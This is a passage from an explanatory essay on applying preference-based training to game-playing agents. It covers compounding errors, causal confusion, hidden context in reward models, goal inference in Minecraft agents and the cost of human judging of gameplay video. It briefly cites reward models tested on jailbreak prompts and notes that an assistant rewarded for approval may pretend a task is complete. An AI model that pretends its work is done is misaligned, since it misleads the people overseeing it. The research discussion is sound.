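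$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

The bound grows with the square of the run's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the loss. If an error never affected later inputs, the expected loss would be at most $\varepsilon T$.

An agent with a 0.1% chance of a serious slip at each step has about a 90% chance ($0.999^{100}$) of completing 100 steps without a slip, but only about a 5% chance ($0.999^{3000}$) of completing 3,000. At ten actions a second, those runs last ten seconds and five minutes. If the agent never recovers from a slip, it loses on average about 5% of the short run and 68% of the long one. If it recovers within 20 steps, it loses only about 2% of the long run, which contains three slips on average.

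Recovering from mistakes matters a lot in long games, but the ten-second runs to the jump pads hardly tested it. The pretrained agent's ability to turn back after missing a pad may matter more than its higher success rate on that task.

Yue and colleagues collected recovery data on purpose. A person watched the agent play, took the controls when it got stuck, steered it back to a sensible position and let it continue. The training loss counted only the person's actions, so the agent did not learn to imitate its own mistakes. These corrections made up less than 1% of the labelled data.

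The team also found that an agent's live input can differ from its training data from the first frame. The team's models did well on recorded play but much worse in live games, partly because the recordings were compressed and the live frames were not. Training and play also used different resizing functions, which produced images that looked the same to people but changed the model's outputs. Chat models avoid this problem because a word becomes the same token in training and in use.

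Errors can compound in text generation too. A language model predicts each token from text that includes more and more of its own output, and one false step in a proof can spoil the rest. If each token had a 0.1% chance of introducing a fatal error, only about 37% of 1,000-token answers would be sound. But most odd word choices do no lasting damage, and a model can write that its last step was wrong and return to it, as people do in some of its training text. Zhou and colleagues found that their model could hold a coherent conversation over several turns although none of its 1,000 fine-tuning examples was a conversation, and that adding 30 dialogues greatly improved this ability.

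Games are less forgiving than text because play continues while the agent decides what to do, and some mistakes, such as falling off a ledge, cannot be undone. Language agents that delete files or send messages face the same difficulty, so whether an action can be undone matters more here than whether the agent is working with text or playing a game.

### Agents that copy their last action

Cloned agents can also learn to predict the right action from the wrong cue, a problem called causal confusion. In a standard example, a driving policy is trained on recordings in which a dashboard light is on whenever the driver is braking, and it learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions very accurately, but on the road the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it never starts braking. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), an account of a competition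 entry, listed both causal confusion and the shift from recorded situations to ones the agent creates itself as known weaknesses of the method.

A game agent trained by imitation can learn to repeat its own previous actions instead of responding to what is on the screen. A player who holds down a key for a second produces twenty identical actions at twenty frames a second, so repeating the last action is usually a good guess. Yue and colleagues still let the policy see past actions, because the agent then held keys down and changed them much as people do. They looked for other ways to make it respond to the screen.

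They first built a toy version of the braking problem. A small network received two useful signals, whether an obstacle was present and whether the brake had been on a moment earlier, along with three channels of noise. The training data contained only perfect driving. The researchers measured

$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, light off}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light on}),$$

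which is large when the network brakes for obstacles and ignores the light. A network with a single linear layer made no progress from a random start, although a linear rule solves the problem perfectly. Networks with more layers learned the rule, and deeper ones learned it faster.

For the full game agents, the researchers replaced half the frames in a recording with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the recorded actions unchanged. The causality score is the KL divergence between the agent's predictions before and after the swap, summed over many points in the recordings. An agent that merely repeats its last action would barely change its predictions, so it would score close to zero. They compared models with 150 million to 1.2 billion weights, trained on 6% to 100% of about 7,000 hours of play. Scores generally rose with model size and data, except at the smallest data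 size, where larger models did not reliably score higher.

That is encouraging for anyone with a lot of recordings, but the score shows only that the agent depends on the picture. It could be relying on the wrong part, such as a brake light. More confident predictions may also produce a larger divergence after the same change. The score kept rising even after the models had begun to overfit, and Yue and colleagues advise reading it together with the test loss.

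Causal confusion has no close counterpart in ordinary text prediction, where the earlier words of a sentence are usually good evidence for the next one and are all the model has to go on. A game agent can instead learn to predict the next action from past actions rather than from what is on the screen. This also weakens the assumption that imitation gives the agent a repertoire of behaviours it can use. An agent that predicts human dodges accurately, but only from the first few frames of each dodge, may never start one itself, and preference training will then have no dodges to reward.

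### Play from a thousand games

More varied recordings might give the base agent a wider repertoire, as more varied text did for language models. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) assembled 40,000 hours of play from over 1,000 games. They used videos in which the player shows a live picture of the gamepad in a corner of the screen, and trained a network to read the buttons and joysticks from it. The network identified button states with 96% accuracy. They then masked the gamepad in the training frames so that the agent would not learn to read the actions from it.

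The raw collection had 71,000 hours, and agents trained on all of it were idle too often, so the team kept only stretches in which the player was using the controls at least half the time. This filter makes the agent more active, but it probably also removes some patient play, such as waiting in ambush or letting a companion go first. A designer who wanted such behaviour might find it rarer in the base agent than in the original recordings.

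Pretraining on other games helps an agent learn a new one, though on average the advantage is modest. For each of two games, Magne and colleagues left the game out of pretraining, fine-tuned the agent on it and compared the agent with a new network given the same data and computing budget. Across different amounts of data, pretraining raised task completion by 10% on average, and by up to 52% for one type of task with 30 hours of data. Both figures are relative, so a 10% gain would take a completion rate from 40% to 44%.

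Agents do worse when they have had no training on a new game. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five unfamiliar 3D games, scored roughly from 0 to 1. NitroGen averaged 0.064 and Open-P2P 0.037. The paper also gives a random player's score for three of the games. On those three, NitroGen averaged 0.060, Open-P2P 0.029 and the random player 0.032. The games test whether an agent follows instructions, which puts NitroGen at a disadvantage because it takes no language input. Even so, preference training on either agent would start with very few successes to reinforce.

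Script2Play averaged 0.640 after training on 150 hours of play by scripted experts. It started from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, so its advantage does not come from the demonstrations alone. In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on Minecraft, one with 8.7 hours of human play and the other with 8.7 hours of scripted play. On tasks absent from both training sets, the copy trained on scripted play led by 9.7 to 18.3 percentage points. The scripts could read the positions of enemies and targets directly from the game, and the researchers kept only runs that completed the stated task. Clear goals and successful examples seem to have helped more here than the variety of human play.

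Whether the recordings contain the particular skill may matter most. When Liu and colleagues trained versions of the agent on different kinds of play, those without combat practice scored zero on a shooting game. Adding another kind of play could even lower the score. An agent trained on dodging scored 0.744 on a survival game, but one also trained on running courses scored 0.427, because it kept moving forward and fell sooner. A developer therefore cannot use hours of training to judge what a base agent can do, and has to let it play and count how often the wanted behaviour appears.

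## Intent that depends on the situation in the game

An agent that can do what its designer wants must also do it at the right moment. Premise 2 is that the designer's wishes do not depend on unstated circumstances, but in a game a good move can become a bad one as soon as another player moves.

People use "goal" to mean four different things here. The stated goal is the instruction the agent receives, such as "get some wood". The recorded player's goal is what the person in the training data was trying to do. The designer's wish is how the studio wants the finished agent to behave, for example as a companion that fetches wood without leaving the player in danger. The norms of the match are what the other people in it accept, which may rule out taking the wood from a teammate's house.

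A chat prompt usually contains the stated goal, while recorded play rarely contains the reason for an action. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GROOT*, give the example of a Minecraft player who stands in front of a tree with an axe. Some players chop the tree and others walk round it to explore, although the frames up to that point look the same. A policy cloned from such recordings learns a mixture. If $h$ is the recent history and $g$ is the player's unrecorded goal, then

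$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_g p(g \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h, g).$$

If 60% of the recorded players chopped the tree, the agent will chop it about 60% of the time, whatever its user wants.

Developers can steer a language model by writing the beginning of a text, because an article's title sets its theme and a question constrains its answer. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *GROOT-2* that earlier low-level actions don't constrain later ones as strongly. The behaviour a developer wants may not begin in any particular way, so earlier frames and key presses make poor prompts.

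### A habit of going left

Jelley and colleagues trained one agent to take the left-hand jump pad and another to take the right-hand one. Suppose the designer actually wants the agent to land away from opponents. The agent trained to go left does this as long as the opponents stay away from the left-hand landing area. If they move there, it still goes left, because it learned to go left rather than to avoid opponents.

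Collecting preferences from real matches might not correct this. In the invented example below, a judge knows where the opponents are and always prefers the better pad, but the reward model has no information about the opponents.

| Situation | Share of comparisons | Value of going left | Value of going right | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents are far away | 70% | 6 | 5 | left |
| Opponents wait where the left pad lands | 30% | 0 | 5 | right |
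| Both together | 100% | 4.2 on average | 5 on average | left in 70% of comparisons |

The reward model learns to score left about 0.85 points above right, since $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. An agent that maximises this score always goes left and gets an average value of 4.2. Always going right would give 5, and choosing according to the opponents' position would give 5.7. Training on these labels therefore leads to the worse of the two fixed choices, even though the judge made no mistakes.

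Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general result about this problem. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judge's choice but does not reach the reward model. Let $u(a,z)$ be the value of alternative $a$ in hidden situation $z$, and let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which $a$ has the higher value, with ties counted as half. The Borda count of $a$ is its average success against all the alternatives in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

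$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

The term "Borda count" comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks alternatives by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. With only two alternatives, the one the majority prefers has the higher Borda count.

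For a game, this means that each situation influences the learned preferences in proportion to how often it appears in the data. A situation in which going left is slightly better has the same weight as an equally common one in which going left loses the match. Developers who oversample quiet matches therefore change which actions the agent learns to prefer, even if every judge applies the same standard.

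More labels of the same kind would not solve the problem. If going left were worth 4 instead of 0 when opponents are waiting, its average value would be 5.4 and it would be the better fixed choice, but the judge would still give the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many it receives.

Hidden influences do less damage when they disturb the value of every alternative in the same random way, because the learned ranking then generally agrees with the ranking by average value. A judge's brief lapses of attention might be an influence of this kind, but opponents at one landing area are not, because they affect only the runs that end there.

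The context also stops being hidden if the reward model's input includes it. A reward model that receives frames showing the opponents can learn when each pad is better, if the comparisons cover both situations. Developers therefore need to deliberately vary the circumstances when they collect preferences, and to record what the judges knew.

### Harmless in one match and harmful in another

The word "harmless" is difficult to apply to key presses, because the same presses may be good in one situation and bad in another. Attacking another player is the point of a duel but a betrayal on a server where people have agreed to build together. Breaking blocks provides stone in a quarry and destroys somebody's work in a village. An agent that blocks a doorway may be keeping zombies out or trapping a teammate inside. Letting a novice win can be kind in a practice game, but in a ranked team match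 it lets down the agent's teammates.

Intent also depends on the situation for chat models to some extent, since a question about drug doses may come from a nurse or a poisoner. But some replies are dangerous whoever asks for them, and a chat model can refuse to write them and do nothing further. A game agent that stops acting is still in the match, so if a healer stands still, its teammates may die, and a companion that freezes in a doorway blocks it.

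Findings about refusal in chat models apply best to the text a game agent writes. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 converses with its user, so ordinary tests for abuse or dangerous advice make sense for its messages. They only partly suit the instructions it receives. To refuse "wreck that house" correctly, an agent would have to know who owns the house and what the players have agreed. A chat model's refusal rate gives little information about whether an agent built on it will trap a teammate.

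For the first SIMA agent, Abi Raad and colleagues dealt with harm largely through their choice of games. They avoided games with extreme violence or biases, set firm limits on content and kept the agent in a closed environment. These precautions restrict what the agent can learn, but they don't determine when an ordinary action is acceptable. For example, most quests in *Goat Simulator 3*, one of the approved games, involve wreaking havoc.

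A chat result on mixed labels probably carries over to games too. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which judges had rated half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a chat model give harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%, but it did no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts. A model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts. A studio would create a similar conflict if it pooled labels from judges who reward winning with labels from judges who reward good company.

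The team's remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something outside the input affects the labels. Developers can then rank answers by a score near the bottom of each one's range, which penalises answers that some judges would strongly reject. In one version, this reduced the failure rate on jailbreak prompts from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

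On the jump pads, the same caution would probably lead the agent to go right, because the value of that choice never drops. The agent would avoid the ambush but also go right when the left was clear. A building companion with the same caution might never break a block, because some players object when it does.

### Telling the agent the goal

An instruction makes the stated goal part of the agent's input. On a set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, a space exploration game, the first SIMA agent succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 11% for a version trained without language and 60% for experienced human players under the same strict judging. Abi Raad and colleagues also interrupted some tasks with a new instruction to check that the agent switched goals. A player could send an agent to the other jump pad this way, if the player notices the opponents and has time to give the instruction.

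These tests covered only single-player interactions, so the norms of a match hardly mattered. The human judges also disagreed about whether agents had succeeded at some ambiguous tasks, which suggests a short instruction can leave even the stated goal unclear.

Instructions in the training data can also misdescribe what the player wanted. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, warns that descriptions added after free play "are not causally tied to the player's intent". A player who falls into a cave and happens to find iron might later say they had been searching for iron. A live instruction from a second person comes before the action, but the data still do not record why that person wanted the action or when the instruction should stop applying.

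The SIMA Team also asked people to compare two recordings by how well each carried out a given instruction. Such a label is much less ambiguous than a general preference because the instruction can be given to both the judge and the reward model. It would not cover anything else the designer wanted, such as the agent staying close to the player on the way.

SIMA 2, which uses a version of Google's Gemini model fine-tuned on gameplay, can infer some of what an instruction leaves out. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house. It can also ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Its success rate was roughly double its predecessor's in the games and research environments it trained on. These abilities help most when the missing information is general knowledge or something the user can easily provide.

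### Reading the goal from a video

GROOT, the Minecraft agent whose goal vectors Zhao and colleagues later tuned, takes a clip of play in place of a sentence. One network, the encoder, turns the clip into a goal $g$, and a policy acts on that goal. During training the encoder receives all the frames $o_{1:T}$ of a recording and produces a distribution $q(g \mid o_{1:T})$. A second encoder produces a guess $p(g \mid o_{1:\tau})$ from the frames up to time $\tau$. Leaving out the averaging over sampled goals and recordings, the loss is

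$$-\lambda_1\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, g) \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(g \mid o_{1:T})\,\|\,p(g \mid o_{1:\tau})\big),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of the two terms. The cloning term makes $g$ useful for predicting what the player did. The KL term limits how much $g$ can contain beyond what the earlier frames suggest, which discourages the encoder from storing every detail of the clip. In the example with the tree, $g$ needs to contain little more than whether the player chops it or walks past.

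Cai and colleagues tested GROOT on 30 Minecraft tasks by asking players to compare videos of different agents. After 1,500 comparisons, GROOT was still far behind human players, but it led the best other agent by 150 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons.

A video can also mislead an agent about the goal. In an example from the later work on GROOT-2, a clip shows a player walking forward and digging up a diamond. In a different cave, an agent that copies the movements falls into lava, while one that has understood the purpose goes round the lava to the diamonds. In the opposite failure, the goal vector contains so little information that the policy ignores it. Cai and colleagues found that the training loss can be about equally low for goal vectors anywhere between these extremes.

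GROOT-2 therefore also learns from a smaller set of recordings with labels, such as sentences describing the behaviour. Its encoder is trained to give a video a goal vector similar to that of its label. When the goal was given as a video, success rose from 22% for GROOT to 36% for GROOT-2 on mining tasks and from 18% to 37% on combat tasks, but only from 75% to 77% on planting tasks. The two agents differ in other ways, so the labels may not account for all of the gain.

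A clip of a player going left on the jump pads could mean either "go left" or "land away from the opponents". A second clip, in which the opponents have moved and the player goes right, would distinguish the two if the encoder could detect where the opponents were. Even a perfect encoder would recover only the recorded player's goal, which may not be what the designer wants.

### An assistant that stays uncertain

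An agent can also treat the goal as unknown and keep revising its guess during play. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same world and share a reward that depends on a goal $\theta$ that only the person knows. The assistant does better if it learns about $\theta$ from the person's actions, and it has no reason to pretend that a task is complete, because its reward depends on the real goal, not the person's approval.

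The test is a Minecraft building game on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The person can see the goal, which is the plan of a house, but the assistant cannot. There are over $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each wrong one loses a point.

PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly learned to build almost nothing, probably because an assistant that doesn't yet know the goal loses points by placing blocks. Even the best of several PPO versions built only 7.2% of the house. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. One network has four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the person's next action, and a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house. During training, a tree search uses these outputs to simulate possible futures. It estimates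 the reward of a pair of actions by averaging over the predicted goals:

$$\hat R(h,a^{H},a^{R}) = \sum_{\theta} \hat p(\theta \mid h')\,R(s,a^{H},a^{R};\theta).$$

Here $a^H$ is the person's action, $a^R$ is the assistant's, $s$ is the current state of the game, and $h'$ is the history after both actions. The assistant can start with work that suits nearly every plan, such as digging out a foundation, and leave the decorations until it has more information about the person's plan. If it builds the walls too high and the person removes one block, the assistant removes the other extra blocks.

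Training the assistant requires a simulated person, which Laidlaw and colleagues created by combining planning with behaviour cloning on 18 recorded building sessions by five people. Working with this simulated partner, their assistant, AssistanceZero, built 26% of the house and reduced the partner's placements and removals by about 65, from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 2.9% and reduced the partner's actions by about four. In a study with 16 real players, the average helpfulness rating out of 5 was 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

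The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because the imitating assistant was fine-tuned on only nine sessions with a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test AssistanceZero against full RLHF. They explain that chat preferences usually compare single replies, whereas over half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements, and nobody can easily judge whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. Comparing whole trajectories would avoid that difficulty, so the experiment leaves open how well preference training would have done.

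A commercial 3D game would also be harder. The assistant received the complete grid of blocks and a record of who had last changed each one, while a game agent receives only the screen. A program could compute the reward from the exact plan that came with every training house, but a designer who wants a companion to be good company has no such plan. The shared reward leaves out opponents and bystanders, so an assistant that perfectly understood its partner could still violate the norms of the match.

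### When there is no time to ask

Defenders of the analogy can reply that chat requests are underspecified too. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. Training on all users' pooled preferences makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money. Laidlaw and colleagues add that training a model to produce single replies that are rated highly discourages it from asking what the user meant. Premise 2 is therefore only roughly true of chat.

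Clarifying questions are easier to use in chat, though, because the user can reply in a few seconds and the answer is normally still valid when it arrives. In a game, a four-second exchange takes as long as 40 actions at ten actions a second, or nearly half of a ten-second run to a jump pad. Some tasks in the SIMA 2 tests had time limits of only three seconds. The player may also have to stop fighting to reply, and by then the opponents may have moved.

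AssistanceZero avoids this problem because it learns by watching its partner, without conversation. That works when the partner's actions reveal the goal early enough, as the outline of a house does. In a slow building game, the agent could also ask a question without much disruption. For faster games, designers can settle the stable parts of the intent before the match, such as the agent's role, whom it may attack and whether it should go easy on a novice. The agent would still have to judge from the screen which pad is safe.

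## What it costs people to judge gameplay video

Even when a designer has decided what an agent should do, someone has to recognise that behaviour on screen. Premise 3 is that judges can compare outputs cheaply and consistently. The jump-pad experiment did not test this because a program did the judging. Other researchers have paid people to watch agents play, and the time this took depended heavily on the videos' length and what the judges had to decide.

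### Clips of one or two seconds

RLHF took its modern form in games and simulated robotics before chat developers adopted it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the score. While an agent practised, the system picked pairs of clips and showed them to a contractor, who could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer.

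Labels are cheap at that speed. Each robotics task used 700 human labels and each Atari game 5,500, which took people between 30 minutes and five hours. The team estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing.

Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time rose roughly in proportion to clip length. When clips were very short, people needed a while just to understand the situation. Longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame. For a fixed amount of watching, many short clips are therefore more useful than a few long ones, provided that the judges can follow them.

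The instructions also made the work easy. Contractors played each Atari game for five minutes, then picked the clip in which "better things happen", ignoring how the agent had got into its situation or how many lives it had left. Someone judging a companion in a 3D game often can't ignore the situation, because it determines whether a move was good.

To measure the quality of the human labels, the team also trained agents on synthetic ones, which a program generated from the true score. On most robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, they did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often matched about 3,300 synthetic ones. The researchers suggest the shortfall may be due to mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated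 the labels on certain stages of play. In *Qbert*, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

People sometimes gave better guidance than the score. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgments did better than one trained with the same type of algorithm on the real score. Human labels also beat synthetic ones for a simulated robot called Ant, apparently because people followed instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

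Judges have to stay available throughout training. When they gave all their labels at the start, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had learned from clips of an agent that played differently, and it captured only part of what mattered. Chat developers also need new judgments repeatedly. Jelley and colleagues note that the makers of the chat model Llama 2 went through five versions of its reward model.

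### Five-minute episodes in a virtual house

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team wanted judgements of much longer and more varied behaviour for *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja et al., 2022). The project used the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house where one player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions and another, the solver, responds. The team first trained a solver to imitate recordings of two people playing together, then had people act as setters for it. Each episode lasted five minutes.

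The researchers found that people could not easily compare two whole episodes, because each had its own room, conversation and tasks. The agent might fetch a cup in one and count chairs in another. The researchers considered restarting the house from the same state and asking the setter to repeat the interaction, but this is often hard to arrange, and long interactions diverge even from the same starting point.

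Abramson and colleagues instead asked raters to judge moments within a single episode. A rater watched the recording from the solver's viewpoint, moved back and forth through it with the mouse, and clicked wherever the solver made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, raters gave positive marks for picking up the duck or entering the bedroom, and negative marks for picking up something else or knocking objects over.

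The team's inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model treats each mark as a preference between an earlier and a later point in the same recording. Let $x_{\le t}$ be the images and dialogue up to time $t$, and let $U(x_{\le t})$ be the reward model's estimate of how well things are going at that point. For two times $t_1 < t_2$, write $U_1$ and $U_2$ for the two estimates. The loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(U_2-U_1) & \text{if all marks between } t_1 \text{ and } t_2 \text{ are positive,}\\ -\log\sigma(U_1-U_2) & \text{if all marks between them are negative,}\\ C\,(U_2-U_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks between them,}\end{cases}$$

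where the constant $C$ sets the weight of the last case. Training ignores pairs of times with both kinds of mark between them.

Suppose a rater clicks "progress" at 20 seconds, when the agent picks up the duck, and "mistake" at 40 seconds, when it drops the duck. The loss pushes the estimate at 30 seconds above the estimates at 10 and 50 seconds. It keeps the estimates at 25 and 35 seconds close together, because nothing notable happened between them. It does not directly compare the estimates at 10 and 50 seconds.

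The agent's reward at each step is the change in the estimate:

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t}).$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck adds nothing to the total, as long as the estimate returns to its earlier value each time.

One marked recording provides many pairs of times, and the researchers added more examples without human help. In about a third of cases, they replaced the instruction with one from another episode, or the agent's words with words from elsewhere, which almost always made the behaviour wrong.

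The judging still took a great deal of human effort. Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes amount to about 30,000 hours of footage. An average of 1.2 raters marked each episode, so watching everything in full would have taken about 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Raters could skip through recordings, which may have reduced the time, but stopping to place marks would have added some. The estimate excludes the time people spent playing the episodes.

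To train the agent on the reward model, the team recreated the starting layout of recorded episodes and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. They used reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning together. In live tests, where people gave an average of 3.5 instructions per episode, the agent succeeded 89% of the time. The paper gives this as both 92% and 93% of the rate that people achieved in the same role. The agent succeeded more often and finished sooner than the one trained only by behaviour cloning. On a set of 162 recorded situations, it also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many weights.

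Abramson and colleagues also trained an agent with programmed rewards on six types of task, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. It did well on those tasks but struggled with instructions from people. This is good evidence that a high score on a few scripted tasks is a poor guide to how well an agent will do with people. It is weaker evidence that human judgements make better rewards, because this agent also practised on a much narrower set of instructions. Scripts for hundreds of tasks might narrow the gap, but people would have to write them.

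The team then ran two rounds of the process on one skill, building towers. Raters marked 55,000 episodes of the cloned agent and 66,000 of the agent that came out of the first round. After the second round, the agent did better than people on a test made for this skill. Few game studios could afford to have 121,000 episodes marked for one behaviour.

Raters may also mark a necessary detour as a mistake, a problem that an overall verdict might avoid. For example, a rater who sees the agent carry the duck away from the shelf may not realize that it is going to fetch a stool. The researchers warn that such marks can teach the agent to avoid necessary detours. They expect verdicts on longer stretches to help, but these would give the agent far less feedback to learn from.

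### The price of a hundred comparisons

Judging $n$ separate pairs of $L$-second recordings takes at least $2nL$ seconds, enough to watch each recording once with no time to think. The larger number of pairs in the table is the number Christiano and colleagues used for each Atari game.

| Length of each recording | 100 pairs | 5,500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 5 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| 10 seconds, as for a run to a jump pad | 33 minutes | 31 hours |
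| 5 minutes, as in the Playhouse | 17 hours | 917 hours |
| 10 minutes | 33 hours | 1,833 hours |

Text can take longer to judge than video. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 100 seconds to read two 200-word replies, or 2.8 hours for a hundred such pairs, about five times as long as the ten-second clips take. Video becomes slow to judge when the behaviour that matters takes minutes to unfold. A reader can also skim a reply or go straight to a doubtful claim, but a viewer who skips through a match may miss the moment that should have decided the comparison.

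The jump-pad study's estimate of less than an hour for 100 comparisons is therefore reasonable. It may be too high, since all the comparisons come from about 15 runs, or two and a half minutes of footage. But comparisons that share runs are not independent. If a consistent judge prefers run A to run B and B to C, comparing A with C adds no information.

Fifteen runs can come in $15!$ different orders, so a complete ranking carries at most $\log_2(15!) \approx 40$ bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A hundred separate pairs can carry up to 100 bits, and they give the reward model 200 runs to learn from instead of 15. The study's largest set, with 500,000 comparisons, also comes from ranking 1,000 runs and carries about 8,500 bits. A person would have to make at least 8,500 choices between pairs to produce that ranking, which would take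 47 hours at 20 seconds each.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Jelley and colleagues suggest saving time by having people rank several recordings at once, as some developers do with chat replies. Counting each comparison as one bit, they calculate that ranking five recordings is four times as efficient as judging one pair. Five recordings give ten comparisons, or two per recording watched, while a pair gives one, or half a comparison per recording.

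This overstates the gain, because the ten comparisons are not independent either. Five recordings have $5! = 120$ possible orders, so the ranking carries at most

$$\log_2(120) \approx 6.9 \text{ bits},$$

or about 1.4 bits per recording. Compared with half a bit per recording for separate pairs, the gain is about 2.8 times. A fourfold gain would require ranking nine recordings at once. Nine ten-second clips are manageable, but nine five-minute episodes would mean remembering the first one 40 minutes after it ended. Jelley and colleagues acknowledge that the extra mental effort of ranking could make the labels less reliable.

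### Consistency between judges

The MineRL BASALT competitions have produced a large public collection of human judgements on gameplay. Entrants build Minecraft agents for tasks that are hard to score with a program, such as making a waterfall and photographing it, or building a house that matches its village. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes the original procedure. A rater watches two agents attempt the same task in the same test environment and picks the one that did better. TrueSkill, a rating system from online gaming, turns the results into a skill estimate for each agent, with a measure of uncertainty. The organisers warned that human evaluations can vary a lot, and hoped only that a repeat would give similar results.

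*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) includes 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 competition. Sixty-five online workers spent 273 hours on them, or 5.4 minutes per comparison, about 80 times as long as an answer took in the Atari experiments. But besides making an overall choice, the workers wrote a justification of about 37 words and answered several further questions, such as which player seemed more human, so each comparison produced about nine answers.

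Judging time rose only slightly with the length of the task. Raters took 5.0 minutes to compare two attempts at finding a cave and 6.2 minutes to compare two attempts at building a house, although human players needed about one minute to find a cave and six and a half to build a house. Watching two full human attempts at the house would have taken 13 minutes, so the raters probably saw shorter attempts by the agents or skipped parts of the longer videos.

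After removing workers who gave poor responses, such as the same answer every time, Milani and colleagues obtained a sensible ranking. Two human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, the winning entry 0.73, and an agent that acted at random −1.35. People can tell an expert from a random agent once enough judgements are pooled. But the ranking has only one score per player for each task, with 17 players, so many errors average out. A reward model has to score recordings that nobody has judged, often from two versions of the same agent that play almost equally well.

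The competition's scores may also combine two different standards. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), which describes the second-place entry, reports that judges said which agent had come closer to solving the task and how human-like each one looked, and that both ratings fed into TrueSkill. An agent that finishes the house with robotic movements could win on the first question and lose on the second. The published data contain separate answers to the two questions, so a designer can decide later how much each quality should count.

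We can't tell from these rankings how often two people would choose the same recording. Most Playhouse episodes had only one rater, so disagreements mostly went unnoticed. When Zhou and colleagues evaluated their text model, *LIMA*, pairs of human judges agreed on 78% to 82% of comparisons, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. If each judge independently picks the wrong answer with probability $e$, two judges agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, so an error rate of 10% gives 82% agreement. Some disagreement about text reflects taste rather than error, but 10% is a reasonable error rate to try on an agent.

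Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested exactly that error rate in *B-Pref*, using simulated judges that know the true reward $r_t$ at every step but make mistakes. For two clips $A$ and $B$ of $H$ steps, a simulated judge prefers $A$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\,\big(r_t^A - r_t^B\big)\right).$$

The judge is consistent when $\beta$ is large and chooses at random when $\beta=0$. When $\gamma$ is below one, it gives more weight to the end of the clip. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 steps, the first step has 0.6% of the weight of the last. Other versions of the judge reverse 10% of their answers, call close pairs a tie, or skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good.

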